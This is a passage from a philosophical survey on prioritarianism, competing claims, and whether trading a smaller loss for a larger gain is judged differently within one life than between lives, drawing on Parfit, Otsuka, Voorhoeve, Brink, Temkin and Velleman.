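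If we ignore the boys' names, the first two rows of results are identical. In each, there is an even chance that one boy will be at 1 and the other at 0.8, or that one will be at 0.7 and the other at 0.8. The total, the sum of square roots and the gap between the boys are therefore the same in both rows, so the difference can't be explained by a utilitarian, a prioritarian or an egalitarian who cares only about the size of the final inequality. To explain it, we have to consider what else might have happened to the *same* boy.

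### Accepting priority within one life

A prioritarian can accept that Ann should have the treatment for the very severe impairment. Porter doesn't find this at all counterintuitive, since the treatment could save her from spending most of her life in bed. He also points out that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cited surveys to support their judgment about the group, but at that point cited none for their judgment about Ann. In their later essay, they cite studies in which people gave far more weight to helping the worst off when different people's interests conflicted than when only one person was involved, though they note that one critic disputes this reading. Several other philosophers, including Roger Crisp and Martin O'Neill, also reject or resist their conclusion about the single person.

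Like Brink, Porter thinks that giving priority to the worse off is compatible with taking the separateness of persons seriously. If prioritarians go wrong, it is in cases involving only one person, where they might fail to appreciate the unity of an individual whose possible loss and possible gain are both hers.

Porter doubts that this unity is always relevant. Suppose that Emma has killed someone and, according to some theory of just punishment, deserves ten years in prison. We could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. On average she would spend seven and a half years in prison, and the person taking the risk is the same person who might go free. But someone who believes she deserves ten years won't think these facts make the gamble just. Porter thinks a prioritarian can similarly say that distributive justice is about protecting people from bad outcomes,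 and that a chance of something better doesn't change what justice requires.

The comparison isn't entirely convincing. Porter mentions Hegel's view that punishment honours the criminal, but most people who think Emma deserves ten years aren't trying to do what is best for her, whereas the stranger who treats Ann is trying only to do what is best for Ann. Porter also accepts the awkward consequence that maximizing one person's expected welfare would be unjust where it conflicts with prioritarianism, even if she would have preferred it. He tries to explain why this seems counterintuitive, and notes that some egalitarians have to accept similar results.

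If Porter is right, prioritarians can keep their view, but Rawls's contrast becomes weaker. Even within one person's life, a larger gain would not always justify a loss, at least when the gain and the loss belong to different possible futures.

### Priority for people's prospects

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) gives a more practical reason for choosing the treatment for the very severe impairment. He imagines an unconscious patient, Dick, in much the same position as Ann. If Dick were awake and asked for the treatment that was expectably better for him, Parfit thinks we should respect his choice, or at least could reasonably do so. But if we don't know what Dick would want, Parfit thinks we should be cautious and avoid some risks that he could rationally take for himself. A prioritarian can therefore treat Dick's own decision differently from one that someone else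 makes for him.

Parfit also doubts that the involvement of a second person matters as much as Otsuka and Voorhoeve think. Suppose that Tom is equally likely to be very badly off, at 10, or very well off, at 80. We can either raise him to 20 if he is badly off or raise him to 91 if he is well off. Now add Ted, who will be well off if Tom is badly off, and badly off if Tom is well off. We can raise either the badly off person to 20 or the well off person to 91. Otsuka thinks we should help whichever of them is badly off, but he doesn't think we have to make the equivalent choice when only Tom is involved and we ignore everyone else. Parfit objects that Tom's chances and possible benefits are the same in both cases, and that if Tom turns out to be badly off and we didn't help him, he has the same complaint in both.

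In *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Otsuka answers a related objection by saying that we should be guided by expected welfare if that is all we have to go on, but not if we can overcome the ignorance behind it. We know that either Tom or Ted is badly off, though not which, and that the larger benefit would go to the one who is better off. When there is only Tom, we don't know whether anyone is badly off. This is a reasonable answer if Tom's complaint is that we helped someone better off when we could have helped him. But if his complaint is just that he was badly off and we didn't help him, it is the same whether or not Ted is in the case.

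Outside these artificial cases, the two sides may agree about what to do. If Tom is badly off, he is probably worse off than most other people, so an egalitarian has a reason to help him even if our choice affects nobody else. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this, but they ask us to ignore other people to find out whether Tom's absolute level matters apart from how it compares with theirs.

Parfit's most important concession is that the weights do shift. In his example, Jack is an unconscious man of forty. One treatment would let him live to 70, and another would give him equal chances of living to 90 or to 60. Parfit supposes that the possible gain only slightly outweighs the possible loss, even with the loss's extra prioritarian weight. He then divides the risk between two patients, so that either Jack will die at 60 and Jill at 70, or Jack will die at 70 and Jill at 90. When Jack has both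 chances, his life expectancy is 75, and we can suppose that Jill's is 70. When Jill has the chance of the longer life instead, his falls to 65 and hers rises to 80.

Parfit suggests that we should give priority to people with poor prospects as well as to people whose lives will in fact go badly. We then have more reason to protect Jack when his life expectancy is only 65. That may be enough to make the risky treatment permissible when he would receive the gain but wrong when Jill would. This explains the judgment without any special rule about how many people the choice affects. But the view now depends on whose chance of a longer life it was, which *g* left out when we applied it only to final results.

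### Competing claims

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think Parfit's revised view still leaves out conflict between people. They show this by adapting an example from Nagel's essay "Equality". A family can move to the city, where its disabled child would get special medical care, or to a suburb, where its healthy child would flourish. In their version, the healthy child's welfare would be 60 in the city and 70 in the suburb, and the disabled child's would be 39 in the city and 30 in the suburb. Total welfare would be slightly higher in the suburb, but Nagel thought it "more urgent" to benefit the disabled child. He allowed that other considerations could outweigh this urgency.

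How much they would have to outweigh it depends on the figures. In *Equality and Priority* (1997), Parfit's version of Nagel's choice gives the healthy child 20 and the disabled child 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 respectively in the suburb. If *g* is the square root, a prioritarian should choose the city on Otsuka and Voorhoeve's figures but the suburb on Parfit's, where the healthy child would gain five times as much as the disabled child would lose.

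The next case involves two families, each with two healthy children who each have an even chance of developing the disability. In one family, Helen and Isaac will either both develop it or both stay healthy. In the other, exactly one of Frank and Gwyneth will develop it. Every child has an expected welfare of 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, and the possible levels of welfare are the same in both families. On Parfit's view, both sets of parents therefore have equally strong reasons to choose the city. But Otsuka and Voorhoeve think Frank and Gwyneth's parents have a stronger reason, because moving to the suburb would certainly make the better-off child even better off at the expense of the worse-off one, whereas Helen and Isaac would gain or lose together.

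Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey call the idea behind this judgment the Competing Claims View. A person has a claim only if their interests are at stake. Their claim to an option is stronger the more that option would benefit them, and the worse off they are than the people whose interests conflict with theirs. When Albert faces both the gain and the loss, only he has a claim, which is naturally seen as a claim to a sufficiently attractive gamble. When the gain would go to Bob instead, Bob's claim to the chance of it competes with Albert's claim to be protected from the risk. Albert's claim is stronger than it would otherwise be because he would end up worse off than Bob either way.

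The view goes back to Nagel's "Equality", which proposes comparing people two at a time. In the simplest version, the more urgent claim takes priority, so many small benefits to others do not automatically outweigh one person's greater need. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey leave open whether and how to add up many people's claims. This is a large gap for a theory of public policy, since most policies affect thousands of people.

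An egalitarian might explain the judgment about Albert and Bob by saying that inequality is unfair in itself, and more unfair if the person who ends up worse off never had a chance of ending up better off. A believer in competing claims need not say this. If Albert is worse off than Bob but nothing could be done for him, he has no claim, and there would be nothing good about making Bob worse off to match. Inequality matters on this view because it affects how strong people's claims are when their interests conflict.

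Parfit replies that competing claims don't require comparisons of this sort. A claim could be stronger because the person making it is badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off. He supports this with two imagined hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer agony for a hundred years. In the other, a billion people each suffer agony for one minute, which makes about 1,900 years of agony in total, compared with 1,500 in the first. Parfit thinks the hell with fifteen people is clearly worse. Prioritarians can explain this because each of the fifteen is much worse off, but egalitarians have no inequality within either world to object to. The example suggests that absolute levels matter, though someone who doubts that a billion single minutes can add up to a century of agony might agree with Parfit for that reason instead.

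A prioritarian could also borrow the idea of competing claims. Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe a proposal by the philosopher Andrew Williams to give extra weight to the worse off only when people's claims compete, and otherwise to do whatever maximizes a person's expected welfare. They say the proposal handles all their cases and is promising. But it gives up an idea that most writers treat as part of prioritarianism, that the importance of a benefit to one person never depends on how anyone else fares.

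The debate between the two explanations is unresolved. In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, O'Brien (2026) discusses another of Otsuka's cases, in which one outcome seems better than another. Prioritarians can explain why, but egalitarians seem unable to. This may be an advantage of prioritarianism in general, but it doesn't remove the difficulty about Ann.

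### Choosing as she would choose

Agmon and Hitchens offer prioritarians a different way to explain the shift. Prioritarians can care about things besides priority, including a person's autonomy. If we have to choose for Ann and know what she would prefer, respect for her gives us a reason to choose it, even if the prioritarian sum favours something else. When the benefits and losses fall on different people, no single person's choice can decide what we should do.

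Agmon and Hitchens distinguish two ways of respecting someone's autonomy. One is to do what she actually prefers. The other is to do what she would prefer, given her own values, if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. If a friend wants to eat healthily but mistakenly thinks sugary cereal is the best way to do it, serving her oatmeal respects her values but not her actual preference.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve had foreseen this explanation, so they made the single person a child too young to have well-informed, rational preferences about the options. Agmon and Hitchens think this creates a new problem. In their version of the choice between the city and the country, the child's welfare would be 40 in the city or 20 in the country if she were disabled, and 50 in the city or 90 in the country if she were healthy. They argue that if we know nothing about her tastes or values, we can't know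 that she would reach 90 in the country, because she might hate the outdoors and love museums. If welfare consists in pleasure or in getting what one wants, we need to know something about her to assign these numbers, and once we know enough to do that, we also know enough to take her autonomy into account.

They accept that this doesn't help every prioritarian. Some philosophers think that certain things, such as education, are good for people whatever they feel about them, and can therefore put a number on the child's welfare without knowing her tastes. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection still applies to prioritarians who think this, unless they also have a suitable view of risk. The expected welfare is 55 in the country and 45 in the city, but the gap between the best and worst results is 70 in the country and 10 in the city. Some decision theorists, such as Lara Buchak, think that a rational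 person may care about such gaps even when it is settled how good each result would be for her. If they are right, a moderate prioritarian who chooses the city is making a choice that a rational, cautious person could have made for herself.

This reply is useful, but it may show less than Agmon and Hitchens believe. We can often tell that something would be bad for a small child without knowing any values of hers that call for respect. Agmon and Hitchens accept that nearly everyone finds a few things pleasant or painful, but think there are too few of these to matter. Yet being unable to sit up for much of the day might well be one of them. If it is, we can compare the treatments for a child who has no relevant preferences, and it still seems to matter whether both chances would be hers or one would be someone else's. Albert and Bob are likewise ten years old so that respect for their choices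 won't decide the case.

### Moving the test from chances to times

In all these cases, we balance one possible future against another, and only one of them will happen. If Ann has the treatment for the slight impairment and develops the very severe one, she doesn't get the benefit later. In the 3-for-5 trade, by contrast, she has the bad afternoon and then the better year. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey note this difference when they say that a greater benefit fully compensates a person in some cases, while in risky cases the two possible futures have only the person in common. We therefore can't assume that a result about trade-offs between possible futures also holds for trade-offs between different times in a person's life.

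For prioritarians the difference is large. Parfit distinguishes those who give priority to people whose lives as a whole are worse from those who give priority to people who are worse off at the time. If we apply *g* to whole lives, and welfare within a life simply adds up, a certain trade within Ann's life causes no difficulty. Going to the dentist might raise her lifetime welfare from 50 to 52, and since *g* always rises, a prioritarian should approve of this at any starting level. But if Ann is at 20 and Ben is at 80, taking 3 from her to give him 5 lowers the sum of their square roots from 13.42 to 13.34. A prioritarian can therefore treat trades over time within one life differently from trades between lives, even though the same formula doesn't allow this for Ann's two treatments. (The result changes if we also give priority to the worse periods within a life.)

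Otsuka's pension example applies the equal-benefits test to gains and losses at different times. He compares diverting a young adult's money into that person's own pension fund with diverting it into someone else's. Suppose a tax reduces a man's welfare by 4 units when he is twenty-five, and the pension gives its recipient 4 units at seventy. If the pension is his own, his lifetime total doesn't change, and anyone who cares only about that total should be indifferent. If his lifetime welfare without the tax would be 80 and the pension goes to a stranger whose lifetime welfare would otherwise be 30, both prioritarians and egalitarians have a reason to support the tax. If the stranger is better off than he is, they have a reason to oppose it.

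The tax is compulsory and its effects are certain in every version, so neither choice nor luck explains why our judgment changes. It changes because the benefit goes to a different person and because of how well off that person is. A trade between two lives can therefore be easier to justify than one within a single life, as well as harder. Many people would rather see the 4 units go to a poor stranger than return to a comfortable taxpayer forty-five years later.

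The 3-for-5 trade gives a less decisive result. If the young man loses 3 units to the tax and gains 5 from his own pension, he ends up 2 units ahead, and we can justify the tax by appeal to his own good, even if he objects that the decision was his to make. If the pension goes to a stranger who was just as well off as he was, at 50, the taxpayer ends up at 47 and the stranger at 55. The total rises, and so does the sum of square roots. On the Competing Claims View, the taxpayer's claim is stronger because he ends up worse off, but the stranger would gain more than the taxpayer would lose, and it isn't obvious whose claim should prevail. Clearly, though, we can no longer justify the tax to the taxpayer by appeal to his own good.

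Even when the pension is his own, he may not find that answer reassuring. Otsuka and Voorhoeve chose young teenagers and a purely physical disability for their examples so that we could safely regard either possible future as the same child's. Forty-five years may change a person much more than such a disability would. A man of twenty-five who feels no connection with himself at seventy may think that the tax takes his money for someone else, whether the pension goes to him or to another person.

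## Conflicts between the parts of one life

Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that a man of twenty-five who feels that his pension will go to somebody else may be noticing something true about what it is to be the same person over time. The man may also simply be short-sighted. But if he is noticing something true, balancing gains and losses within one life raises some of the problems that Rawls found in balancing them between lives, and the claim that it is acceptable within one life needs its own defence.

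### What joins the parts of a life

Parfit compared a person's survival to a nation's. The Norman Conquest weakened the continuities of people and government that made England one nation, and it may be unclear whether the same nation survived. Nobody finds this mysterious, because once we know what changed and by how much, there is nothing left to find out. Parfit thought the same is true of people. On this view, which he later called reductionism, a person's identity over time just consists in physical and psychological continuity. He thought most of us are inclined to believe instead that identity involves a deep further fact, which must hold completely or not at all.

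Psychological connections include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a character trait. These direct links vary in number and strength, so connectedness comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of such links. At seventy, Ann may remember nothing of a particular day when she was twenty, but if on every day since then she remembered the day before, the chain of memory is unbroken. So she can be continuous with her twenty-year-old self but only weakly connected to that self.

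In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a man of ninety, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. He certainly did it, but so little now connects him with the young man in the brawl that he may no longer deserve punishment. When connections are this weak, Parfit finds it natural to speak of an earlier or later *self*. He uses these terms only to mark that the connections have weakened, much as historians divide up the history of one country, and not to name a new kind of thing.

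### When 5 units count for less than 3

Suppose that Ann's concern for her future may follow the strength of her connections to it. Let *c* stand for that strength, from 0 for no connections to 1 for the closest there are. (Parfit offers no such scale, so the numbers are only illustrations.) Measured by her present concern, the 3-for-5 trade is worth

5*c* − 3.

If *c* is 1, the trade is worth 2 units. If *c* is 0.5, the later gain counts as only 2.5 units, so the trade loses half a unit. The trade breaks even when *c* is 0.6, the same as the break-even chance that Ann would live to enjoy a better year after the dentist. In this case Ann is certain to live and to receive all 5 units, but she cares less about them.

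This discount does not justify missing the dentist. Parfit says that his connections with himself tomorrow may not be very much closer than those with himself next year, so a *c* of 0.5 applies to choices about a time decades ahead, such as saving for a pension. The discount also differs from the pure time preference that Sidgwick and Rawls condemned, because it depends on the strength of the connections, not on time itself. Someone who hardly changes between thirty and seventy would have little reason to discount over those years.

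By the same arithmetic, if Ann gains 3 units now and loses 5 in old age, the trade is a gain of half a unit when weighted by her present concern. She would still lose all 5 units at seventy, and her lifetime welfare would be 2 units lower. Parfit considers a boy who starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. Parfit concludes that we can't call every such choice irrational, though some discounts may be too steep, and that we should instead criticize great imprudence as morally wrong. If he is right, the fact that a trade would be worse for Ann on the whole doesn't settle whether it is rational for her to make it.

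In his 1982 essay, Parfit defended this discount with the general premise that it isn't irrational to think an important relation less important when it holds to a lesser degree. Shelly Kagan persuaded him that this begged the question, since an opponent can say that concern for one's own future is an exception, and repeating the premise doesn't rule that out. Parfit then argued more directly that connectedness is one of our two reasons for caring about our future, along with continuity, so it can't be irrational to care less when there is much less connectedness. This is plausible, but a reason doesn't always weaken along with its basis. For example, a faded ticket still admits you to the whole concert as long as somebody can read it.

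In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink objects that the discount gives people too little reason to improve themselves. An addict who gives up his addiction, or a neo-Nazi who learns tolerance, changes a great deal. If that change weakens his connections with his future, he has less reason to make it, as if he would be making it for somebody else. Yet we expect self-improvement to be prudent. Brink also points out that change needn't weaken connectedness if the person plays a suitable part in bringing it about. This limits the discount, but it also weakens the objection about the addict, who presumably does much to bring about his own recovery.

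Brink also argues that personal identity depends on continuity, which doesn't fade merely because there are few direct links across fifty years. Parfit can accept this, because he denies that identity is what matters. He imagines dividing into two people, each fully continuous with him. He argues that he would be neither of them, but his relation to each would contain everything that matters in ordinary survival. If he is right, a theory of identity doesn't settle how much Ann should care about herself at seventy.

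Another argument is that all the parts of Ann's future are equally hers. Parfit calls this true but trivial. All his relatives are equally his relatives, but his distant cousins couldn't use this to claim as much of his estate as his children. Brink replies that an estate belongs to one member of the family. If we were dividing something that belonged to the whole family, equal shares would seem right, even though some members are closer to each other than others. Parfit and Brink therefore disagree about whether Ann decides as she is today or as the person whose whole life is at stake. Some parts of her future are more distant from her, in a way that might matter, only if she decides as she is today.

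### Fairness inside a life

Parfit also asked whether it would be fair to impose a hardship on a child for the sake of a greater benefit that will go either to the same child as an adult or to someone else, such as his younger brother. The child is too young to be cheered up by either prospect. Most people think it matters who benefits, because the hardship at least can't be unfair if the child himself benefits. A reductionist will be less sure, because many of the child's psychological connections to the adult will disappear during adolescence, and the child doesn't care what happens to the man he will become. As Parfit puts it, we might say that the benefit will go only to his adult self.

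This thought can lead in opposite directions. We might give principles of fairness a wider *scope*, applying them within lives as well as between them. The hardship might then be unfair to the child even if his adult self gains, or might require a much larger gain to justify it. Or we might give these principles less *weight* everywhere. A benefit compensates for a loss only if the same person receives it. If being the same person is a less deep fact than we had thought, it may matter less whether a benefit compensates the person who bore the loss or goes to somebody else.

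Widening the scope of distributive principles restricts the balancing of gains and losses within a life, and giving these principles less weight loosens the restrictions on balancing between lives. The table shows how both changes affect a 3-for-5 trade across fifty years of Ann's life and a 3-for-5 trade between Ann and Ben.

| Change in our view of fairness | From Ann at twenty to Ann at seventy | From Ann to Ben |
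|---|---|---|
| None | A larger gain is enough | Needs a further justification |
| Wider scope only | Needs a further justification | Needs a further justification |
| Lower weight only | A larger gain is enough | Needs less further justification |
| Both | Needs a little further justification | Needs less further justification |

If distributive principles have less weight, utilitarians have a new answer to Rawls, who accused them of fusing everyone into one person. Parfit suggested that they may instead be regarding each person as less unified. They would then be treating benefits and burdens as if it made no moral difference where they fell, rather than as if they all fell within one life. He granted that Ben's gain does not compensate Ann, a stranger, for her loss. But utilitarians can claim that his gain outweighs her loss without supposing that Ann and Ben are the same person.

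The comparison with nations supports this. Suppose we can help only one of two suffering nations, and could relieve more suffering in the one that was more fortunate in earlier centuries. Most of us wouldn't allow more total suffering to make the two nations' histories more equal. Parfit thought a reductionist might treat two people the same way, and help the one whose suffering we can relieve more, even if the other has suffered more in the past.

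Nagel objected that a theory of identity can only determine the size of the units between which we should be fair. Parfit replied that changing our view of the facts often makes it reasonable to give a principle less weight, and that nobody had shown why this couldn't happen here. But he still needs a reason to think that it does. If I learn, for example, that a friendship consists of nothing beyond shared memories, habits and affection, I needn't conclude that it is less important than I thought.

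In 1973, Parfit judged that the two changes together would favour utilitarianism. He was more cautious in his later book, claiming only that utilitarianism is more plausible than it would be if there were a deep further fact. He left open how much more plausible, and thought it would still be implausible to give fairness no weight.

The same book describes a more radical view, that only the deep further fact could make compensation over time possible and that, since there is no such fact, nothing next year can make up for Ann's bad afternoon. Compensation would have to be simultaneous, as when a sublime view makes up for the freezing wind on your face. Parfit thought it reasonable either to accept this position or to reject it. Anyone who accepts it needs another reason to go to the dentist, and utilitarians can supply one. We think doctors are right to choose the operation that will cause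 an unconscious patient the least total suffering, even if all of it comes in one period. Perhaps they are right simply because suffering is bad, and not because the patient's life is a unity. If so, the reason for balancing within one life applies equally to balancing between Ann and Ben.

### Bad periods in good lives

One can care about how welfare is spread over a life without thinking that Ann at seventy is like another person. In 1989 McKerlie explored the idea that equality, or priority for the worse off, might apply between periods of lives. This requires only that how people fare during a period matters, as well as their lifetime totals. Suppose Ann and Ben live through the same two periods. Ann's welfare is 9 in the first and 1 in the second, while Ben's is 1 and then 9. Someone who compares only their whole lives finds no inequality, since each total is 10, even though there is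 a large inequality between them in each period.

Giving priority to worse periods also changes the dentist trade. In that example, Ann has 4 units in each period if she stays at home, and 1 and then 9 if she goes. If we add the square roots of her welfare in each period, both options score 4, even though going gives her 2 more units in total. If she started at 16 in each period, the same loss of 3 and gain of 5 would raise her score from 8 to 8.19. If she started at 3.5, they would lower it from 3.74 to 3.62. The trade is thus harder to justify when she is already badly off at the time of the loss. That seems reasonable for years of misery but rather fussy for an afternoon, so anyone who accepts such a view has to say how long a period is.

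Donald Bruckner proposes to base prudence on a hypothetical agreement, as Rawls did with justice. The parties to Bruckner's agreement represent the temporal parts of a single person whose present preferences conflict with her later ones. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat such an agreement as a choice, as Rawls does, or as a bargain, as Gauthier does. Bruckner thinks that principles of prudence come from a choice, and that his reasons for this equally support the view that principles of justice come from a bargain. A contract within one life can therefore still differ from a contract between lives, but Rawls would have to give up his own account of justice to accept this difference.

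Daniels (1996), in *Problems with prudence*, works in the other direction, treating the competition for resources between young and old as a question about how a prudent person would allocate goods between the stages of a single life. Suppose a scheme takes 3 units from every young adult and gives 5 to everyone who reaches old age. On any particular day it might take from Ben, who is twenty-five, and give to Ann, who is seventy-five. But if Ben lives to seventy-five and the scheme still exists, he will get 5 units himself.

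Daniels wants to replace a difficult problem with an easier one. He acknowledges that he loses his motivation for doing so if the boundaries between persons aren't so important, or if similar problems arise within a life. He also assumes that rational people care equally about all parts of their future. But if Ben's connections to his old age are at 0.5, he is giving up 3 units for what he now counts as 2.5. And if periods matter in themselves, we can't fully answer a young man who is badly off by telling him that he will one day be old.

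### Which part gets the compensation

Anyone who says that a sacrifice cheats part of Ann has to say which part. Brink argues that once we divide a person into parts, there seems to be no reason to stop before we reach momentary slices. But a slice doesn't last long enough to act or to benefit from an earlier act, so compensation doesn't apply to it. A slice also can't complete a worthwhile project.

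Longer segments can do these things, but they overlap. Suppose Ann has a painful operation at thirty-five that makes her life better at forty-five. The segment from thirty to fifty contains both the pain and the benefit, while the segment from twenty to forty contains only the pain. Ann on the operating table belongs to both, so we can't say whether the patient is compensated until we pick a segment. Brink thinks the natural choice is the longest one, the whole person. Even aims that don't concern a whole life require the segments to cooperate, if only because they share a body. Brink credits this point partly to Christine Korsgaard's work on the unity of agency. He compares the segments to the strands of a rope, which we can pick out even though what we notice is the rope.

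Brink argues that Ann can make a decision today on behalf of her whole life, even though much of it hasn't happened yet. He compares this to a country, where officials pass laws and start wars on behalf of the whole population, which doesn't do these things itself.

*Prudence and Perdurance* offers a rival account, on which the agents are short-lived clusters of a person's deliberating stages. A whole life contains too many contradictory beliefs and desires to have reasons of its own, and a momentary slice is too brief to deliberate. Critics worry that some parts of a person would spend three months learning to swim for a month on the barrier reef that they would then miss. The paper replies that the stages that decide to learn have their own reasons for doing so, and also some reason to promote the welfare of every later stage. This second reason may be weak, so the account doesn't imply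 that Ann should accept every 3-for-5 trade across fifty years.

Brink's argument works best against critics who treat each part of Ann as a separate claimant that must be compensated for its own sacrifices. It is less effective against someone who holds that compensation over time is impossible, since that person already agrees that momentary selves can't receive it. It also doesn't refute McKerlie's idea. Ann is the one who suffers in a bad period, and we can compare periods without treating them as beneficiaries, just as we can tax people by the year without treating years as taxpayers. But the choice of periods may be arbitrary. If we merge the two periods in the dentist example, only the total counts, and Ann should go to the dentist.

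The objection about overlapping segments doesn't affect the view that discounts for weak connections, because that view doesn't involve segments. Against it, Brink has to rely on his claim that the whole person decides.

### When a person's ideals change

That claim is hardest to accept when people expect to lose the values they now live by. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. In middle age he asks her to consent. She may feel that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists.

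Brink answers that if the older man really were someone else, prudence wouldn't require the younger one to make sacrifices for him. Since they are parts of one life, the young man should give weight to whatever reasonable ideals he will later have. He can often avoid the conflict, because his choices now help determine what he will value later. He also doesn't need to accommodate worthless ideals. The difficult cases are those where both sets of ideals are valuable and the conflict is unavoidable, as it might be for an athlete whose early career would leave her without an education and in poor health later. Brink recommends a compromise if there is one. If there isn't, he allows either modest success with both ideals or full pursuit of one, chosen by a method that gives each an equal chance, such as a coin toss.

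This is surprising from a defender of temporal neutrality. If two ideals would contribute equally to Ann's life, someone who simply maximizes can pick either without flipping a coin. We offer equal chances to two people who have equal claims to something they can't share. So even Brink allows something like fairness within a life, as Rawls did when he said that a person should be able to justify a plan to herself at every age.

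### Adding by person or by day

Temkin (2019), in *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good*, gives a reason for not treating times like people. On the first day in his example, one person is well off and two are badly off. On the second day, those three are well off and six new people are badly off. On the third day, nine are well off and eighteen are badly off, and the pattern continues forever. Every day the badly off outnumber the well off by two to one, yet each person lives for a hundred years and has only one bad day. In the reversed outcome, each person has one good day and then nearly a century of misery. This outcome is better on every day but worse for every person, and Temkin thinks it is clearly the worse of the two.

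The utilitarian formula adds up welfare over all persons and all times, and in a finite world the order of addition doesn't matter. In this infinite world it does, because every life in the original outcome is good if we total each life first, but every day is bad if we total each day first. Anyone who agrees with Temkin must give lives priority over days here, which is some support for Rawls's belief that the boundaries between people are special. But the support is limited, because a utilitarian can agree that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone, and that principle doesn't tell us what to do when Ann loses and Ben gains. Temkin also notes that, on a reductionist view of identity, there are other cases in which times seem to take priority over people, so his example can't settle the argument with Parfit.

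Temkin thinks times can matter apart from the people who live in them. He imagines a pill that would give each of us 120 flourishing years but prevent us from populating any century after the next three. He finds this very objectionable, although he would have little objection to a pill that left distant planets empty instead. He suggests that it is good for different periods to contain good lives, apart from the benefit to the people who live them.

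### The story of a life

David Velleman's objection to adding doesn't depend on dividing Ann into parts. *Well-Being and Time* describes two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being. One begins with deprivation and struggle and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Many people think the first is better. Velleman's explanation is that the value of a long period depends on how the events in it are related, as they might be in a story, and not that happiness counts for more when it comes late.

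The MIT course notes *SENSORY Welfare Hedonism* quote another of his examples. Two lives each contain ten years of marital strife followed by contentment. In one, the person regards the bad years as a dead loss, and in the other as the foundation of their later happiness. The bad years are equally bad in both lives, but they are "redeemed" only in the second.

To apply this to the 3-for-5 trade, suppose Ann loses 3 units while studying for an exam. In one version she passes and gains 5 from the work that passing leads to. In the other she fails but later gains 5 from an unexpected inheritance. Both versions leave her 2 units ahead, yet on Velleman's view the first may well be the better life, because her studying led to the gain. The sum doesn't reflect this difference, even though Ann is undoubtedly the same person throughout.

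Brink's replies don't answer this objection, because it doesn't require any part of Ann to receive compensation. It is also compatible with temporal neutrality, as Brink accepts. His emphasis on projects and ideals that span a life makes the view more plausible, since how well a project goes doesn't depend only on how Ann fares each day she works on it.

A book chapter that shares Velleman's title, *Well-Being and Time*, defends adding up the good in a life and subtracting the bad, and lets narrative matter only when it affects experience. A defender of this view might say that we prefer the improving life because we imagine pride in its later years and regret in the later years of the declining life. But the two lives' equal sums are supposed to include such feelings already, so the defender must say that any remaining preference is a mistake. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's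 Shape*, finds it plausible that an upward slope makes a life better, and asks what would best explain this. The explanation matters because a life can improve by sheer luck, without the later good redeeming the earlier bad.

Michael Slote questions whether all times of life have equal status. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he argued that we tend to discount the successes and misfortunes of youth and old age compared with those of mature adulthood. We may do this, but that doesn't justify it, and a child's misery isn't any milder because adults later think it unimportant.

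Velleman's view also bears on Rawls's claim about balancing gains and losses between lives. If the 5 units go to Ben, whom Ann has never met, his good year can't make her bad afternoon the foundation of anything in her own life. But a mother who goes without for years so that her daughter can study may come to see those years as redeemed by her daughter's success, even though the gain is in her daughter's life. She might reasonably think them better spent than if she had made the same sacrifice for a slightly larger pension.

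## Whether someone else may make the trade

A mother who goes without so that her daughter can study has decided for herself what her sacrifice is for. Ann's brother gave her no such choice when he cancelled her holiday and paid the money into her pension. Since she lost 3 units and will later gain 5, he might defend himself like this:

1. It is rational for Ann to give up 3 now for 5 later.
2. The separateness of persons is no objection to the trade, since Ann both loses and gains.
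3. Therefore someone else may make the trade for her.

We can call this the licence inference, because it turns a reason that Ann has into a licence for somebody else. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we add that the separateness of persons was the only possible objection. Without that hidden premise, the brother has answered one objection but hasn't shown that he may make the trade.

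The hidden premise is easy to miss because critics of utilitarianism were arguing about the trade with Ben, and they used the dentist as a case nobody would object to. We naturally remember that balancing within a life was fine and forget that Ann was doing the balancing herself. We rarely make this mistake elsewhere. Even if accepting a job in another city is rational for Ann and affects nobody else, her brother can't accept it for her.

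### The case for the brother

Still, the inference has a lot in its favor. The complaint about the trade with Ben was that Ann bore a loss and got nothing back. If repayment is what matters, who chose the trade seems irrelevant, since the 5 units will be worth as much to her in old age whoever arranged them. The figures already include her annoyance about the holiday and any harm from having no say. So if her brother leaves her alone, her own welfare ends up 2 units lower and nobody else is better off.

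In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson makes a similar point in defence of some paternalism. He says that when we consider overriding a person's right against paternalistic interference, we are always weighing that right against the same person's good. Ann benefits if we refuse to sacrifice her for Ben, but it is harder to say who benefits if we refuse to make her better off against her will.

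We also accept such trades readily when the person is a child. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, imagines a parent whose child has a painful disability. Moving to the city for treatment would take the child away from their friends and from the countryside, which gives them some relief, but they would flourish afterwards. Steuwer thinks the parent may move if and only if the later benefits outweigh the earlier losses. He finds the question harder if the burdens would fall on a healthy sibling instead. With one child, the parent makes something very like a 3-for-5 trade on somebody else's behalf, and the balance of gains and losses seems to determine whether the parent may make it.

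In the earliest version of the contrast that Steuwer could find, someone else also makes the trade. In 1758 the Welsh philosopher Richard Price examined the view that public happiness is the only standard of justice, and asked what difference there could be, on this view, between "communicating happiness to a single being" whose enjoyments exceed its sufferings and making many people miserable so that a greater number can be happy. He thought the second was plainly shocking. In the first case, someone else hands out the enjoyments and sufferings, and the being's own choice plays no part.

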